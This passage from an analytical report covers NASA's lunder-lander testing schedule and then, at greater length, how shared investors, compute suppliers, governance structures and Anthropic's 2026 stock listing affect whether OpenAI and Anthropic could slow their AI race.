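CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported that NASA said on 23 October 2026 it would not choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers until testing showed which was the obvious choice. The two designs carry different risks. *SpaceX или Blue Origin?* (2026), in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, explains that Starship would refuel in orbit, meet Orion near Earth and carry it to the Moon. Blue Origin would use three extra rocket stages to avoid moving supercold fuel between spacecraft, but it would need a complicated series of launches and dockings. Each company must land on the Moon without a crew before NASA will let astronauts use its lander.

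This condition is much easier to check than a calculated risk of 1 in 270, but the landings don't test everything that could kill a crew. According to New Space Economy's summary of a 2026 audit by NASA's Inspector General, neither company has to include complete life-support systems, airlocks, or the full sequence of taking off and docking with a crew. *No Manual Control, No Rescue Plan, No Margin* (Turner, 2026) adds that, according to the audit, NASA and SpaceX still disagreed about whether astronauts must be able to fly the lander by hand, and NASA had no way to rescue a crew stranded on the early missions.

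The schedule may make it hard to act on bad test results. *NASA'S Human Landing System*, by the programme's manager, Creech, describes tests that continue until late 2027 for SpaceX and early 2028 for Blue Origin. SpaceX still has to show that it can transfer fuel between ships, and Blue Origin has to resume flights of its New Glenn rocket. NASA wants to launch the first landing mission in early 2028 and hopes to launch a second that year.

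Having two landers should make it easier for NASA to reject one that fails a test, because the mission could still go ahead if the other was ready. It helps much less if both are doubtful when the date arrives. NASA would then have to choose between flying a doubtful lander and waiting while China prepared its own landing, which Isaacman expects within three years. Commercial Crew had no rival of this kind. In the earlier example, a payer that is itself in a race loses much more by waiting, so the danger must be greater before it refuses.

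Isaacman doesn't accept that speed and safety conflict in this way. In prepared remarks that Cowing (2026) published as *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, he called it a delusion that "more time, more money, and flying less somehow make our work safer." There is some support for his view, since years of delay didn't fix Starliner's thrusters, while Crew Dragon and Falcon 9 became reliable partly by flying often. But many of those Falcon 9 flights carried satellites, and NASA made SpaceX complete seven flights with the final design before it put a crew on board. For the first crewed Moon landing, NASA has asked each company for one landing without a crew beforehand.

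## Investors shared by rival AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic can raise money from many sources, whereas Boeing and SpaceX couldn't easily replace NASA, the main customer for the spacecraft it funded. By June 2026, about 90 venture capital firms and other money managers had invested in both AI companies, according to WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* (2026). They made up about 42 percent of OpenAI's investors and a third of Anthropic's, so OpenAI had a little over 200 investors and Anthropic about 270. Some investors on such lists bought their shares second-hand, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out, so the companies received no new money from those purchases.

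### Who backs both companies

Three funding rounds in 2026 brought in far more than all the earlier ones. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February and another $65 billion in May (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI closed a $122 billion round in March (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's announcement lists 28 investors, 19 of whom are also listed in one or both of Anthropic's announcements. The 19 include the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the asset managers BlackRock and Fidelity, and Singapore's state investor Temasek. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, co-led a round at each developer. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund appears only on Anthropic's February list, while SoftBank and Thrive Capital appear only on OpenAI's.

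The largest sums came from technology companies that also sell computing to the developers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) gives the amounts that Amazon and Nvidia agreed to put into OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) gives the terms of Amazon's latest investment in Anthropic, and BTW Media gives the terms of Microsoft's and Nvidia's. The terms of Google's investment in Anthropic come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) and two articles by Luis Rijo on Anthropic's stock market filings. The figures up to early 2025 come from FTC staff. Gigawatts measure the data centres' electrical power.

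| | Money for OpenAI | Money for Anthropic | Computing for OpenAI | Computing for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50bn agreed in 2026, of which $35bn is conditional | $8bn by early 2025; $5bn in April 2026, with up to $20bn more to follow | Cloud services and Amazon's own chips | Up to 5 gigawatts; Anthropic to spend over $100bn in ten years |
| Nvidia | $30bn in 2026 | Up to $10bn, agreed in November 2025 | At least 10 gigawatts of systems | Systems in Microsoft's data centres |
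| Microsoft | $13.75bn by early 2025; more in 2026 | Up to $5bn, agreed in November 2025 | Cloud services | $30bn of cloud services |
| Google | None known | $2.55bn by early 2025; $30bn that Google can tie to revenue; about $10bn planned for the stock market listing | Cloud services | About $121bn of cloud services |

Some of these sums may overlap, and many are promises that depend on later events, but the developers have promised to pay their backers much more than they receive from them. Anthropic agreed to spend $100 billion with Amazon when Amazon invested $5 billion, which Amazon may later raise to $25 billion. Anthropic also agreed to spend $30 billion with Microsoft, which promised to invest up to $5 billion. A backer with such a deal profits from the developer's growth even if its shares never pay off.

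Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic but few votes. The November filing projected that after the listing Amazon would own 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent, in shares that generally carry no votes. An October contract capped Amazon's stake at 12 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the later figure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, but later share sales have diluted that stake. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the board.

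Amazon, Google and Microsoft have much more power over Anthropic as suppliers than as shareholders. Their online marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic says the three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors," according to EconoTimes. Any of them could probably hurt Anthropic more by slowing its sales or chip supply than by voting against its management.

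### Buying a voice for safety

A few early backers gave money because they feared what AI might do. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and $10 million a year was roughly a third of what it spent in 2017. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI, not from the research the money would pay for. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

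The grant gave Open Philanthropy a vote on OpenAI's board and regular access, but no veto over what OpenAI built or how fast. The grant's influence also shrank quickly. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft put in $1 billion, more than thirty times the grant. Open Philanthropy could no longer have slowed OpenAI much by withholding money, though Karnofsky kept his board seat until 2021.

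It's hard to judge whether Karnofsky's board seat made OpenAI safer. He may have influenced decisions that never became public, and OpenAI employed safety researchers throughout those years. Several of them left to found Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy on AI. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. His move could reflect a low opinion of OpenAI, but he is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

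Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had worried about AI for years, led Anthropic's first large funding round in May 2021, which raised $124 million and included Moskovitz. Tallinn had earlier backed DeepMind. He wanted to gain some influence over leading developers and to take the place of investors who cared less about safety. Anthropic adopted unusual safeguards, such as the trust that elects most of its board, but its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety and might have done this without being asked.

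By April 2023 Tallinn thought his strategy had failed. He told the news site Semafor that he doubted his investments had made AI development safer. A month earlier he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He still considered Anthropic more careful than its competitors but wasn't sure that anyone should be doing such work. In most of the race models, adding another developer increases the danger, which supports his worry.

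In 2025 Moskovitz moved Anthropic shares reportedly worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle, so that the gains would go to charity rather than to him. This made it harder to accuse him of funding safety causes for profit, but it did not increase his influence over Anthropic.

When an investor concerned about safety loses or sells its shares, the next owner may not have the same concern. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency businesses, which presented themselves as funders of work to prevent catastrophes, invested about $500 million in Anthropic for non-voting shares. The businesses later collapsed, and in 2024 their bankruptcy managers sold the stake to repay creditors. The largest buyer in the first sale was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund.

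### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's investors had little formal power when its nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

Microsoft couldn't reverse the OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman, but it could hire away most of the company's staff. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to use its models, so it could have continued much of the work.

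Other investors also pressed the board, and some looked into suing it. Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Employees would probably have lost that sale if the company had collapsed, so they had a financial reason to sign as well as loyalty to Altman. He was back by 22 November, and only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up the next year.

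Microsoft had an excellent outside option, while the board had almost none. The directors reportedly sought one by asking Dario Amodei whether Anthropic would merge with OpenAI, but he declined. Microsoft's threat was also credible, because if the board had held out, Microsoft would have gained most of the people it had been paying for.

A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the directors had fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. The episode therefore does not clearly show investors overriding a safety decision. But a board that stopped a project on safety grounds could face the same threat if its staff disagreed and another company was ready to hire them.

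### Asking investors to choose

OpenAI asked investors not to fund five competitors while it was raising $6.6 billion in October 2024, as Reuters' *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (2024) reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024) lists them as Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, the search company Perplexity, the business software company Glean and Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had just founded.

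OpenAI's request that investors not back its competitors had no legal force. A person who knew of the request told The Information that an investor who later backed a competitor would face no penalty. Altman later described a narrower rule in a court filing, under which investors with access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made more than a passive investment in a competitor. This rule protects OpenAI's confidential information, but a fund that doesn't need the information can still finance a competitor.

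Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that venture capitalists were backing rival AI developers, a practice once taboo among them. Sequoia, an investor in OpenAI since 2021, and Altimeter, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, were both joining Anthropic's February round. Three months later, both firms helped lead Anthropic's next round.

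The investors' reasons for owning shares in both developers are unrelated to restraining anyone. One told WIRED that it was like owning both Pepsi and Coke, and the economist Steve Kaplan suspected that some firms feared missing the next big thing. Madrona Ventures ended up with shares in both by accident, through a start-up it had backed.

Honoring OpenAI's request also became expensive. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, including $65 billion of new money, so shares bought in the February round more than doubled in value in under four months. OpenAI offered investors nothing to make up for missing a gain of that size. OpenAI's own March 2026 round was $122 billion, more than 18 times its 2024 round, and it couldn't raise that much while turning away every fund that had also backed Anthropic. Thrive Capital, which led OpenAI's 2024 round,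 appears on neither of Anthropic's 2026 investor lists, so the request may have worked on OpenAI's closest allies.

### What the money depends on

None of the three announcements of the 2026 funding rounds mentions a safety condition. Anthropic wrote in May that it expected the money to advance its safety research, computing capacity and products. Investors would have no right to take their money back if Anthropic changed this spending plan.

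The publicly known investment conditions reward growth instead. Of the $50 billion that Amazon promised OpenAI, $35 billion depends on OpenAI either listing on the stock market or reaching a technological milestone. The milestone condition resembles the progress bonus that makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The public parts of Anthropic's contracts are similar. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes funding that depends on how many chips arrive and how much revenue Anthropic earns. The chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for chips, at 9 percent interest. The rate rises to 13 percent on debt issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic receives none of this debt as cash, so it can use the funding only for chips. Large parts of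 the published contracts are redacted, including prices and revenue targets. The redacted parts could contain a safety condition, but a financier that wanted credit for one would have little reason to hide it.

The closest thing to a safety condition came from public officials. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but the amount would shrink if OpenAI did not reorganise its business by the end of the year. The reorganisation needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities. They didn't object, but they obtained promises in return. OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit can also stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

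The attorneys general had a kind of leverage that the investors lacked, because OpenAI could have replaced a fund that asked for these promises but could not replace either state's attorney general. The attorneys general also had no money at risk, so they had less to lose than SoftBank if the deal failed. Their conditions still depend on enforcement, and the nonprofit's committee has to judge the safety of products made by a company in which the nonprofit owns a large stake.

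### Selling shares to everyone

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its preliminary terms were to sell about 801 million new shares to the public at $70 to $78 each, which would raise about $59 billion at the midpoint. It also planned to raise $26 billion through a private share sale at the same time. A fund that refused to invest $1 billion over a safety concern would have withheld just over 1 percent of the total.

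Anthropic had plenty of cash before its listing. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI, which might list in 2027, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, had widened its sources of money. It raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks in March and had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion.

A dissatisfied shareholder has less leverage over an AI developer once it goes public, because a listed company can sell new shares to anyone and depends less on any one investor. While the company is private, a large investor can at least decline to join the next funding round. Dario Amodei worried about this kind of influence in a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025. He explained why Anthropic should seek money from the Gulf states, but admitted that hopes of further investment might make it harder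 to resist those states later.

A shareholder can also sell, but this takes no cash from the company. If a great many shareholders sold, the share price would fall, making it more expensive for the company to raise money or pay employees in shares. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's market value closed at about $1.76 trillion on its first day of trading and had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. A safety-minded fund could hardly cause a fall that large.

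The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes, so investors can't outvote them, whether they want more caution or less. Mowshowitz reads the filing as giving the founders and employees together the power to overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not a safety body. Anthropic's caution therefore depends mostly on the people who run it, and shareholders would have trouble stopping them if they wanted to slow down.

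By November, Anthropic had signed commitments worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, although that revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier. Spread evenly over the two decades that Rijo mentions, the commitments would come to about $3.7 billion a month. Anthropic could pause its research and keep selling its existing models, but unless its suppliers released it, it would still have to pay for computers it had ordered in the expectation of rapid growth.

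According to the same filing, Anthropic spent $5 billion in one quarter on computing under short-term contracts, which the company says costs significantly more than computing booked years ahead. If one of these suppliers cut it off, Anthropic would have to rent more on those terms, and might not find enough.

Listing gives outsiders more information. The public can now read parts of Anthropic's contracts and see who controls its votes. Anthropic disclosed in the November filing that it might "imminently" reach a point, defined in its safety policy, at which AI dramatically speeds up its progress. A company that misleads investors about such things can face lawsuits, which may make the safety statements in its filings more reliable than those in a press release.

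So far, warnings about risk haven't deterred many investors. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the shares still sold. Mowshowitz thinks the document played down the danger even so. He also infers from it that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI, and that the company won't slow the most advanced research unless the rest of the industry does too.

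### A brake nobody has used

Investors with stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic could in theory help the two developers slow down together, which each says would be easier than slowing down alone. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that, within a fortnight in June 2026, both developers published papers calling for a global slowdown in the most advanced AI development, released new flagship models and filed confidentially to list their shares. A shared investor could ask both for the same safety test at the same time. It could also help each check what the other was doing, much as the Rothschilds sometimes carried assurances between governments.

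Investors that supply computing are best placed to impose limits on AI developers, because withholding chips would hurt a developer far more than selling its shares. But these investors also develop AI models, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have reason to distrust any limit they imposed, and competition authorities would have reason to investigate it. Venture capital firms don't have this conflict of interest, but they have no chips to withhold.

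There is also no public sign that any investor in both companies has tried. The public record can't rule out such influence, since private pressure might leave no trace and a developer may be more careful because it knows what a backer would think. But when investors wanted a chief executive back in November 2023, they quickly used their influence, and journalists learned of it within hours.

The evidence that shared investors have fuelled both sides is much stronger. Nvidia is the clearest case because it invests in developers that buy its chips. Axios' *Nvidia almighty* (2026) reports critics' complaint that this is circular, because Nvidia's own money may be funding some of the demand for its products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has answered that the investments will earn tremendous returns at low risk. At the end of July, Nvidia had promised another $25 billion to AI developers,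 companies that finance data centres and other private firms (Nvidia, 2026). Like the shipyards that armed Argentina, Chile and Brazil, it earns more when each customer has to keep up with the others.

Of the 39 investors that Anthropic named in February, 17 also joined OpenAI's round the next month. The developers could plausibly have replaced any one of these funds, but it is less likely that they could have replaced all of them, because few others can invest tens of billions of dollars at once. If each of the 17 had backed only one developer, at least one of the two would probably have raised less or paid more for the money, and the race might have been less even. By backing both, the investors helped to keep the two developers close together, and in contest models, rivals race hardest when they are close.
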